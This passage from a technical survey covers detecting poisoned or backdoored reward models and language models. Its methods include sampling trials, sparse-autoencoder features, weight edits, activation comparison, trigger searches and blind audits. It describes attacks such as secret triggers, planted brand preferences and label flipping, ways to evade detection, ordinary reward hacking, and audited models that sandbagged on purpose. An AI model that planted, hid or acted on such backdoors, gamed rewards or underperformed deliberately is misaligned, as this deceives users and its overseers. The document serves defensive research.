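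They also looked for the sampler's split behaviour without using the keyword. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 responses and tested whether the high-scoring and low-scoring ones formed separate clusters in a language model's internal representation. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", but only 44% of them contained it, so the method is better at suggesting a trigger than at deciding whether a given prompt has one.

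Lamparth and colleagues arrive at similar advice from their theorem about reference policies. They recommend running the reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short PPO or GRPO run, starting from at least two reference policies of different lineages. They also advise reporting the scale of the scores and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These features need tracking together because they can be correlated. In about 14,000 answers to people who had described a personal conflict, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward model that favours short answers could therefore make a policy more flattering.

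Using two samplers and two reward models separates most of the explanations:

| Where the change appears | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect reward model only, both samplers | The suspect model rewards the feature | Confirm with counterfactual pairs |
| Suspect reward model only, one sampler | The other sampler rarely writes the feature | Draw more samples from it |
| Both reward models, one sampler | The sampler links the feature to quality | Inspect the sampler's training data |
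| Both reward models, both samplers | Ordinary reward hacking, or poison in shared data | Add a reference model with other training data |

Few published evaluations report both the quality of the trained policy and changes in its other features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers that propose fixes for biased rewards. Twelve measured the trained policy and reported a gain in quality, but none of the 30 reported how the policy's other features had changed.

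### Cost and stopping point

At 200 tokens per response, the best-of-N trial described above generates 6.4 million tokens once and scores them twice. This takes little compute compared with training a policy, and a tester can add reference models without generating anything new. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because every combination needs its own training runs. Testing two reward models with two starting policies and four random seeds, the number Lamparth and colleagues used, requires 16 runs. A small policy may be an acceptable substitute for a larger one, since Rando and Tramèr's 7B and 13B policies became vulnerable at the same poison rate, but no one seems to have checked this for much larger policies.

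How long a trial run should last is hard to predict. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and health tasks, with one of four planted biases each time. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the biased score had pulled away from the unbiased one and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Exploitation began earliest, at step 68, with a bias towards phrases of blessing on the health task. With a bias towards self-praise, it began at step 460 on the health task and step 478 on instruction following. In two of the eight settings it never began, perhaps because the policy hardly ever produced the rewarded feature by chance.

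A trial that stopped after 100 steps would have caught two of the eight biases, and one that stopped after 500 would have caught six. The policy was quicker to exploit features that already tended to occur in its successful answers, and slower to exploit features that were rare or interfered with the task. Step counts don't carry over between training setups, but this pattern probably does. A planted preference for an unrelated brand resembles the features that the policy was slower to exploit.

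Running longer has a drawback, since Baumgärtner and colleagues' re-ranking suggests that the suspect and reference models become harder to tell apart once the sampler has changed. Saving the policy at regular intervals, for example every 50 steps, lets the tester compare early and late responses. The tester should also fix the length of the run beforehand, because training until something odd appears will eventually turn up something odd in any reward model.

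### Ordinary reward hacking

Policies also exploit untampered reward models. In Rando and Tramèr's baseline, trained entirely on clean data, both policies answered "Sorry, what?" to a question about running over someone blocking the road. The reward model judged only harmlessness, so an evasive answer probably scored well. Longer answers, heavier formatting and exaggerated confidence are common results of ordinary training, so finding one of them is weak evidence of tampering.

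A tester can be much more confident that poisoning caused a change if the change is specific and irrelevant to the prompt. In one of Baumgärtner and colleagues' examples of planted praise, advice about wrinkles ends by mentioning Coca Cola. If the responses the suspect model chooses name the same company on 31 unrelated prompts, and those the reference model chooses name it on only one, ordinary reward hacking is a poor explanation.

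An attacker who targets length or flattery is much harder to catch, because untampered reward models also push policies toward longer or more flattering answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trials with five untampered reward models lengthen answers by 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, and that the suspect model lengthens them by 45%. The suspect has the largest increase, but the t-test used for counterfactual pairs, which compares the suspect with several reference models, gives a probability of about 8% for a gap that large. More prompts would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of reference models, and each additional one has to be trained on data the developer trusts.

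## Looking inside the reward model

The checks described so far use only the reward model's scores. A developer who has the model's weights can also follow the calculation that produces a score. In the usual design, that calculation ends with a simple sum.

### The score as a weighted sum

A reward model built from a language model converts a text into lists of numbers, called activations, one layer after another. The list that the last layer produces at the final token is the last hidden state, $h$, which has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The model multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

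$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

The constant cancels in the margin between two responses:

$$m = w \cdot (h_a - h_b).$$

Poisoning may alter the weights $w$, the earlier layers that produce $h$, or both. In every case, if poisoning makes the model prefer one response over another, their hidden states must differ along the direction of $w$.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hidden state has three entries and $w = (2, -1, 0)$. A plain answer to a question about party planning has the hidden state $(0.5, 1.0, 0.2)$. The same answer with a soft drink recommendation has $(1.2, 0.8, 3.2)$. The difference is $(0.7, -0.2, 3.0)$, and the margin is

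$$2 \times 0.7 + (-1) \times (-0.2) + 0 \times 3.0 = 1.6.$$

The third entry changed the most and contributed nothing, so a tester who only looks for large changes in activations would be misled. The first entry supplied 1.4 of the 1.6 points. But the sum doesn't show why the model rewards the recommendation, because the first entry could track length, enthusiasm or the brand. A longer answer with no recommendation would also gain 1.6 points if it raised the first entry by 0.8.

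Testers can try to build a direction for a named concept from examples, such as by taking the average difference between the hidden states of confident and unconfident answers. Nadaf (2026) did this for six concepts in the Skywork model with *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. Adding the "confidence" direction to the model's activations raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposites, so the two directions probably shared something else that the model rewards.

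If the poisoning uses a secret trigger, a tester learns little from the last hidden state beyond what the scores show. The trigger word is in the prompt, which both responses share, and earlier layers combine it with the content of each response. By the last layer, the tester sees only that the trigger flips the sign of the difference between the two responses' hidden states along $w$, which they can already tell by comparing the margins with and without the trigger.

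### Tracing the score back through the layers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the last hidden state is the final total. The score of a 32-layer model is therefore a sum of 65 contributions, one from the input and two from each layer, plus the constant. A tester could hope to locate the layer that holds a planted preference by checking which contribution favours the planted response.

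Nadaf tested this idea on two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, using about 695 RewardBench pairs. In the Skywork model, the preferred response's lead reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single $w$. Its lead formed earlier, on average 64% to 78% of the way through depending on the category, and the depth varied more from pair to pair. In both models, one part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

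But a large contribution did not mean that the model depended on that part. Nadaf replaced each part's activations on the preferred response with those from the other response, reran the model and measured the change in score. Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing part of the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. A large effect isn't a good guide to which part is responsible either, since changing the first layer changes what every later layer receives. The comparison used one pair per category, so the exact correlations are unreliable, but they are reason enough not to assume that the layer adding the most points is responsible for the score.

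### Sparse autoencoders

A hidden state has fewer entries than the number of concepts a model can represent, so concepts overlap in the same entries. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i z_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength in this text, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt vector while allowing only a few of the $z_i$ to differ from zero. A person or a language model then reads the texts where a feature is strong and gives it a name.

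If the autoencoder works on the last hidden state, each feature has a fixed price in points:

$$r \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot f_i).$$

A tester could list the features that raise the reward most and look for one that shouldn't affect it, such as a brand name. Nadaf proposes this kind of analysis but has not run it.

Testers may not need to train an autoencoder for every reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on a base language model reconstructed a reward model's activations about as accurately. But average accuracy on ordinary texts can be high even when reconstruction fails on rare ones, and a base model's autoencoder was not trained on what poisoning added to the reward model.

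### How SAFER finds safety features

Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find what a reward model's safety judgements depend on. Their method, SAFER, has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on safety preferences, and record its activations three quarters of the way through the layers.
2. Train an autoencoder with 16,384 features on those activations, with at most 64 active at a time. Training starts with 100 million tokens of general web text and continues on the last token of each sentence in the preference data.
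3. Score each feature by how much more active it is in preferred responses than in rejected ones.
4. Have GPT-4o rate the top-scoring features for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, and keep those rated 5. This left 32 features.
5. Score each preference pair by how much more strongly the preferred response activates the safe features, and how much less strongly the unsafe ones.

The contrast score in the third step is

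$$s_i = \frac{H_i^+ - H_i^-}{H_i^+ + H_i^- + C},$$

where $H_i^+$ and $H_i^-$ are the feature's total activation over all preferred and all rejected responses, and $C$ is the average of $H_i^+ + H_i^-$ over all features. A score near 1 means that the feature appears almost only in preferred responses, and a score near −1 means the reverse.

The constant $C$ keeps rare features from reaching the top by chance, but it also pushes a rare target down the list. Suppose $C$ is 100. A common feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores $200/500 = 0.4$. A feature for a planted brand name, with totals of 4 and 0, scores $4/104 \approx 0.04$, even though it never appears in a rejected response.

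People rated 500 randomly chosen features from the same texts to check GPT-4o's ratings. The two sets of ratings matched exactly for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. The 100 features with the highest contrast scores also received much higher safety ratings than 100 random ones. So GPT-4o recognizes the topic about as people do.

Recognizing a feature's topic is easier than describing what the feature does. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but the feature's contrast score was +0.59, meaning it was far more active in the preferred responses of a safety dataset. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal. Another feature, which GPT-4o described as stressing the importance of avoiding harmful content, was more active in rejected responses, so a tester who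 read only the descriptions would misjudge both features.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a feature related to refusing harmful requests affects the score. They multiplied its activation by five, which raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points on 20 ordinary chat pairs. The test is small, but it is better evidence than a description of the feature because it measures the effect of changing it.

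### What SAFER was used for

Shi and colleagues used the pair scores to choose which training labels to flip, which produced the poisoned models whose safety scores fell while their chat scores held up. They also used the pair scores to clean the data, removing the pairs whose preferred response looked least safe. Removing 4% of the pairs this way raised the safety score from 92.3% to 94.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model gained 14 correct answers out of 740, compared with 5 when 4% of the pairs were removed at random. That difference of 9 answers is about one standard error of a single score.

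Neither experiment looked for an unknown implanted preference. The autoencoder came from an untampered reward model, and Shi and colleagues measured only accuracy in the poisoned models. They cleaned the published data, not the versions whose labels they had flipped.

Even so, the cleaning method might work against a category attack. When an attacker flips the label on a pair where one response refuses a dangerous request, the dangerous response becomes the preferred one. The pair then falls to the bottom of the ranking, among the pairs that SAFER removes. The method needs a reward model and an autoencoder that never saw the flipped labels, and a tester who already suspects the category. It would not work against an attack that targets a brand, because none of the 32 features concerns brands.

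Training the autoencoder and extracting the features took about 15 hours on a single RTX 4090D graphics card, compared with 150 hours for training the reward models.

### Editing the final weights

Once testers have examples of a bad preference, they can try to remove it without retraining. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing only $w$.

They first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. Each pair has a sound answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a sound answer to add one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The remaining 419 come from an existing test of instruction following. Eight public reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but one of them did so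 in only 21% of the pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat.

For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four legal categories where it did worst. Within each category, they took the training pairs where the model preferred the flawed answer, averaged the hidden-state differences (flawed minus sound) and scaled the result to length 1. They then subtracted from $w$ its component in the space spanned by these directions:

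$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto that space. At $\alpha = 1$, the model stops rewarding the flaw's average direction. Above 1, it penalizes that direction.

In the soft drink example, the difference $(0.7, -0.2, 3.0)$ gives the direction to remove. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights change from $(2, -1, 0)$ to about $(1.88, -0.97, -0.50)$, and the recommendation's advantage drops from 1.6 points to zero. The longer answer still gains about 1.5 points, so the edit is fairly specific. But the third entry, which had no effect before, now has a weight of −0.50, so any response that raises that entry by 2 for an unrelated reason loses a point. Averaging over many pairs cancels some of these accidental components, but Liu, Bo and colleagues had only 3 to 20 pairs per direction.

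The table gives the share of pairs in which the sound answer scored higher, before and after the edit. The last column covers only RM-Bench's "hard" comparisons.

| Reward model | Edited categories | Other categories | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM, 3B | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
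| Skywork V2, 3B | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX, 8B | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The edit raised accuracy on the edited categories by an average of 24 points. (The paper's text gives 21.1, which doesn't match its table.) Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data raised it by about 7 points. On the other categories, fine-tuning did slightly better, with an average gain of 2.2 points against 1.0 for the edit. According to the paper's text, the edit raised accuracy on the other categories for all eight models, but in the table it fell for three.

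The edit lowered accuracy on parts of RM-Bench, by 7 points on math for GRM and by 7 points on code for the smallest Skywork model. The average gain on RM-Bench may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when they chose $\alpha$.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to isolate a flaw. The estimated directions overlapped with a general style direction, which the researchers computed from the difference between long and short answers that were both sound. Removing only the part unrelated to style improved accuracy on the edited categories by 5.3 points on average, while removing the full direction improved it by 16.7. Most of the benefit therefore depended on also changing how the model treats style.

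HARVE needs known bad pairs, so it is a method for repairing a reward model, not for discovering poisoning. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested it on flaws that came from ordinary training, not on an implanted preference. It could suit a reward model poisoned with a brand preference, because the tester can write pairs with and without the brand name.

A trigger would be harder to remove this way. Suppose the trigger reverses the difference between a harmful and a harmless response, from $\Delta$ to $-\Delta$. Both lie on the same line, so removing that direction from $w$ also removes the model's ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones on ordinary prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's results, the margins reversed most strongly where the model had been most certain, which suggests that something like this may happen.

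### Detectors that need the training data

Researchers looked for signs of poisoning in activations before anyone attacked reward models. Two methods from 2018 examine a classifier's activations on its training examples. Activation clustering splits each class's activations into two groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most, then flags the examples that lie furthest along it.

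A reward model has no classes, but a tester could apply either method to the difference in hidden state between the labelled winner and loser of each training pair. The spectral method would work poorly at low poison rates. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is shifted by a distance $d$, the variance along that direction increases by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. Suppose ordinary pairs have a variance of 1 in the poison's direction and 10 in their most variable direction. The poison's direction becomes the most variable only if $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ exceeds 9, which takes a shift of about 14 standard deviations at a 5% poison rate and 43 at 0.5%.

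Both methods also need the tampered training data, which a developer has after buying the dataset but not after downloading a finished reward model. The victim of Entezami and Naseh's platform attack also lacks it, because the attack flips the labels after the upload.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare two models, so they don't need poisoned data. They fine-tune a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the activations still differ.

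In one test, researchers examined a language model trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the full trigger. The group about Harry Potter was 3 to 6 standard deviations above the average group, depending on how they measured the difference. A tester could have identified the topic from the ranking without suspecting it beforehand.

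The method also worked on two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models that had learned, from poisoned preference data, to obey harmful requests when the prompt ended with a secret string. When the prompt contained the string, the difference was 65 and 95 standard deviations above normal for the two models, by one measure. The method could not recover the string from prompts that lacked it, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts that would reveal the backdoor. Groups of harmful requests ranked high, but Haselhorst and colleagues warn that two clean models may also differ on these requests if they learned to refuse in different ways. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used one of the same poisoned models to show how difficult it can be to detect backdoors from activations.

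Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the public model's. In all six settings, the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have activated it. They tried this with only one backdoor, and all their suspects were language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A tester could adapt the method to reward models by fine-tuning a reference reward model in the same way. Because the last step is linear, the tester could measure the remaining difference along $w$ and ignore differences that don't affect the score.

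A crosscoder is another tool for comparing two models. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models, with a separate direction in each. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the usual measure, for a base model and its fine-tuned version:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert},$$

where $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$ are the two directions of feature $i$. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 0 means that only the fine-tuned model does. If the base model were a reward model trained without the suspect data and the other one the same model after further training on it, a planted preference might appear as a feature with a value near 0. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to miss features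 that only one model has, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both. Other methods, such as those in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), compare the texts that two models write.

Nadaf compared the Skywork and ArmoRM reward models by how the preferred response's lead grew from layer to layer. On one representative pair per category, the two models' curves had correlations between 0.81 and 0.85, even though the models have different designs. Since the curves are this similar for such different models, comparing them would probably not distinguish a poisoned model from its clean counterpart.

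*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests how well the internal representations of reward models capture six kinds of preference. A good result on such a test would not rule out a trigger attack, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned models could still recognize harm.

### Rare features and missing examples

A sparse autoencoder learns features that reduce its average reconstruction error, so frequent concepts take priority. In Shi and colleagues' autoencoder, the average feature is active on at most 64 of every 16,384 activation vectors, or 0.39%. If a brand name appears in 0.1% of the pairs, and in a tenth of the sentences in those pairs, it affects about 0.01% of the vectors. That is up to 39 times rarer than the average feature, so the autoencoder may represent the brand only with a general feature for drinks or companies. A larger autoencoder trained on text that mentions the brand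 often would be more likely to separate it, but someone has to choose the brand first. An autoencoder cannot learn a feature for a secret trigger that never appears in its training text.

SAFER's contrast score, HARVE's directions and Nadaf's concept directions also depend on pairs that already contain the target. The 32 safety features came from safety data, and HARVE's directions from pairs that had already fooled the model. The same methods would find cooking-related features and directions if applied to pairs about cooking.

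A tester who doesn't suspect a particular target could use the pairs on which the suspect and reference models disagree most. If four of the 20 largest disagreements involve the same company, the average hidden-state difference will contain a fifth of the company's effect, mixed with whatever caused the other 16 disagreements. If the test set never mentions the company, the average will contain none of its effect.

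## Searching when the attacker's target is unknown

The most sensitive tests of a reward model start from a guess at the attacker's target. A developer with no particular target in mind could write a long list of possible targets and test each one with edited pairs. Testing the whole list takes less work than one might expect, but writing a list that contains the actual target is much harder.

### What ten thousand guesses cost

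Suppose the list holds 10,000 brands, people, topics and trigger words, and the tester checks each one at the usual 5% level. In a clean model, about 500 of them will look suspicious by chance. The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all of these false alarms by lowering the limit for each candidate to 0.0005%. A difference must then exceed 4.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 73% to 28%, roughly what Rando and Tramèr's trigger caused at a 5% poison rate, takes

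$$n = (4.56+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.73\times 0.27 + 0.28\times 0.72}{0.45^2} \approx 58$$

pairs per model, compared with 16 for a single known target. The full list takes 580,000 pairs. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for 50,000 rewrites, so editing that many responses would cost around $700. A quick screen of every candidate, followed by a strict test of the flagged ones on new pairs, would bring the total down to about 240,000.

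| What the tester tries | Candidates | Pairs per candidate | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected target | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| A list of names, topics and words | 10,000 | 58 | 580,000 |
| Every token in Llama 3's vocabulary, as a trigger | 128,000 | 69 | 8.8 million |
| A prompt feature combined with a response feature | 100 million | 99 | 10 billion |
| Every two-token trigger from the same vocabulary | 16 billion | 121 | 2 trillion |

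Testing combinations of prompt conditions and response properties is prohibitively expensive. Wang and colleagues' attack on "How" questions used such a combination. With 10,000 possibilities for each part, there are 100 million combinations, and the rewriting alone would cost about $12 million. Weak effects are also expensive to find because they require more pairs. Wang and colleagues' main attack moved the preference for longer answers by only nine points, and finding a shift that small among 10,000 candidates would take about 1,900 pairs per candidate, or 19 million in all.

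The number of tests is not an obstacle to finding single attributes with a strong effect, but testing cannot reveal a target that is missing from the list being tested.

### Scoring every token

A list can be complete if it covers something finite, such as a model's vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten public reward models score every token in its own vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores shows which answers a reward model favours without anyone having to guess them beforehand.

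For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring tokens were variants of words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest included slurs and words for violent crimes, but also "pathologist" and "blacks". A tester would want to know about the last two, which few people would have thought to check, but nothing suggests that anyone planted those low scores. Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training may have taught the models to avoid terms that are offensive in some contexts and acceptable in others.

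They also scored about 7,500 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where volunteers say which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The volunteers put "Black people" at about 200th place, while the ten models put it at about 6,600th on average. The models agreed only moderately with each other, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.55. Five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A tester who saw "Sports bra" ranked first might well suspect a clothing company, but these are ordinary public models, so an odd ranking is only a reason to test a candidate.

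Many targets are longer than one token. To search for longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which improves a string by swapping one token at a time and uses the gradient of the score to choose promising swaps. GCG doesn't try every string, so it can miss the highest-scoring one, and many of the strings it found were ungrammatical. A search can also miss the target if it uses the wrong prompt. A reward model that favours soft drink recommendations in party advice may not favour a soft drink as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Nobody seems to have run a token search on a reward model with a known implant, so we don't know how often it would work.

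Ranking the tokens with a reference model as well, then listing the largest differences, should remove many of the oddities the two models share. The reference model should have the same base model as the suspect, because the base model can also affect the rankings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts and compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "friends". On prompts that asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher.

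One developer trained reward models from Llama and Gemma bases on the same preferences, but the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two bases with identical data and settings, so the training data did not cause it. A tester who compared a Llama-based suspect model with a Gemma-based reference would find these words near the top of the list of differences, perhaps ahead of anything an attacker had planted.

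### Candidates from the suspect data

A developer who has the suspect dataset can search it for the target. One way is to take each word in the dataset and count how often a reference reward model agrees with the labels of the pairs that contain that word.

Rando and Tramèr's untampered 7B model agreed with about 73% of honest labels and would have agreed with 27% of the flipped ones. If the dataset has 50,000 different words and the tester corrects for testing all of them, about 33 pairs containing the trigger are enough to detect that gap, and their smallest attack used 212.

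The planted brand mentions would also be detectable, though less clearly. Baumgärtner and colleagues' untampered model agreed with the labels on about half of the poisoned pairs and 72% of the clean ones. Detecting that difference takes fewer than 200 pairs, and the researchers added 2,000 poisoned pairs to Anthropic's data.

The pairs this scan flags are only candidates for poisoning, because labels on contested subjects also disagree with a reference model more than usual. The scan would miss Wang and colleagues' length attack unless the tester also grouped pairs by length, since the flipped pairs had no word in common. It would also miss Entezami and Naseh's platform attack. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of scan on poisoned preference data.

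Without the dataset, the tester can still collect words from a trial run, such as names that appear mostly in the suspect model's top choices.

### A competition to find triggers

Secret triggers are the hardest targets to list because they can be any string. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find them. The organizers trained five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat models on poisoned preference data, each with a different trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as measured by an unpoisoned reward model.

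The vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so there were roughly $3\times10^{22}$ possible strings of just five tokens. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. On a scale where 0% is the harmfulness of answers without a trigger and 100% is their harmfulness with the real triggers, the best team reached 91%, the next 84% and the third 65%. Five teams scored below 25%. The second-place team recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

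The two leading entries began with the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens. All five models came from the same base, so a token whose embedding differed sharply between one model and the other four might be part of that model's trigger. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 tokens, leaving at most about 900 million five-token strings. For the fifth, 480 tokens remained. The team then searched by swapping tokens at random and keeping each swap that made the answers more harmful.

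Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have several models that differ only in their poison. But a developer who trains a reference reward model from the same base as the suspect has one such model to compare it with, and one may be enough to reveal the tokens whose embeddings changed most. The contest was easier than a real audit in other ways. Entrants knew that every model had a trigger and what it did, and the organizers hinted that the trigger strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The poison rate was 25%, fifty times the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr's trigger corrupted a reward model, and a lower rate would probably change the embeddings less.

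Working out how a small change to the trigger affects the score should be easier with a reward model. Entrants couldn't compute this because they had to generate answers before they could score them. With a suspect reward model, the tester can fix two responses and calculate how each token in the prompt affects the margin between their scores. GCG could then search for strings that reverse that margin.

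A string that reverses the margin may not be the one the attacker planted. In one of the contest's models, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no token with it. Even random strings lowered one model's average safety score from 2.78 to −0.50. Trying the discovered string on a reference model isn't a fair check, because the search tuned the string to the suspect model. The tester should run the same search against both models and compare how quickly and completely it succeeds.

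### Targets near the planted one

The list may not need to contain the exact target if the poison also affects similar inputs, as it may have done with Coca Cola and Pepsi. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PoisonBench* using triggers with a natural order. They added a line stating the current year to every prompt in a preference dataset. Pairs marked 2022 or 2023 kept their honest labels, while the 3% marked 2024 or 2025 had poisoned labels that favoured less helpful answers. The researchers then trained language models on the data with DPO, tested them with years that did not appear in training, and used a public reward model to rate the helpfulness of the answers.

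| Year in the prompt | Labels in training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Honest | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| 2024 and 2025 | Poisoned | 27.3 | 18.4 |
| 2026 | None | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | None | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models had learned something like "2024 or later", so a tester who tried only 2027 would have found the backdoor. With version numbers, the effect also spread to higher versions that were not in the data, at nearly full strength in Qwen and more weakly in Llama.

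The effect spreads less reliably to paraphrases of the trigger. When the trigger was the question "What do you think?", six paraphrases lowered helpfulness on average 18% as much as the original did in Llama and 26% as much in Qwen. The closest paraphrase, "What are your thoughts?", had 40% of the original's effect in Llama and 58% in Qwen, while others had almost no effect.

Suppose the 10,000 candidates fall into 200 families of 50 similar ones, and the tester tries one member of each. If that member shows half the planted effect, each test needs about 180 pairs and the whole search 36,000, instead of 580,000. If it shows only 18% of the effect, each test needs about 1,300 pairs, and the total is still only 263,000. More importantly, the search can work even if the target is not on the list, as long as a similar candidate is.

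An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger with no related phrases. When Fu and colleagues taught models to mention Tesla, the trigger "SUDO" raised the rate of mentions by 97 percentage points in Llama and 99 in Qwen. "What do you think?" raised it by 6 and 65 points, and "please" by 7 and 3. Strings that didn't fit their surroundings tended to work best, and such strings are also the least likely to have related phrases. But anyone who can search the training data can easily spot an out-of-place string.

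The Tesla experiment also shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the base model. With the same poison rate and trigger, the average frequency of the four content targets (Tesla, Trump, Starbucks and immigration) rose by 0.7 points in one 9-billion-parameter model and by 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B. A search designed for a 45-point fall would miss many weaker implants. These results all come from language models' answers, and the spread may differ in a reward model's rankings, although DPO minimizes the same loss used to train reward models.

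### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The published audits tested language models, not reward models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model using 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team found the hidden behaviour in audits of this kind, even after tens of hours of work. It also describes an audit of five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

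Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues, can give auditors a starting point. It runs a fine-tuned language model and its base model over ordinary web text. At each position, it subtracts the base model's logits (the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token) from the fine-tuned model's and records the tokens with the largest increases. Tokens recorded repeatedly form the candidate list. For instance, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher logit even in text on other subjects.

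In tests on models with several injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. That is a good result for a method that doesn't require guessing the attacker's target, but an auditor who relied on it alone would miss most of the biases. The method also needs the original base model, or at least a model with the same vocabulary.

Diff Mining doesn't carry over directly to a reward model, which returns one number for a whole text. A language model gives the logits of all 128,000 tokens at once, while a reward model would have to score 128,000 versions of the text. It takes less compute to train a small policy against the suspect reward model and apply Diff Mining to the policy before and after training. If the policy is trained to the optimum, the change in a response's log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the response's reward plus a constant that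 depends only on the prompt.

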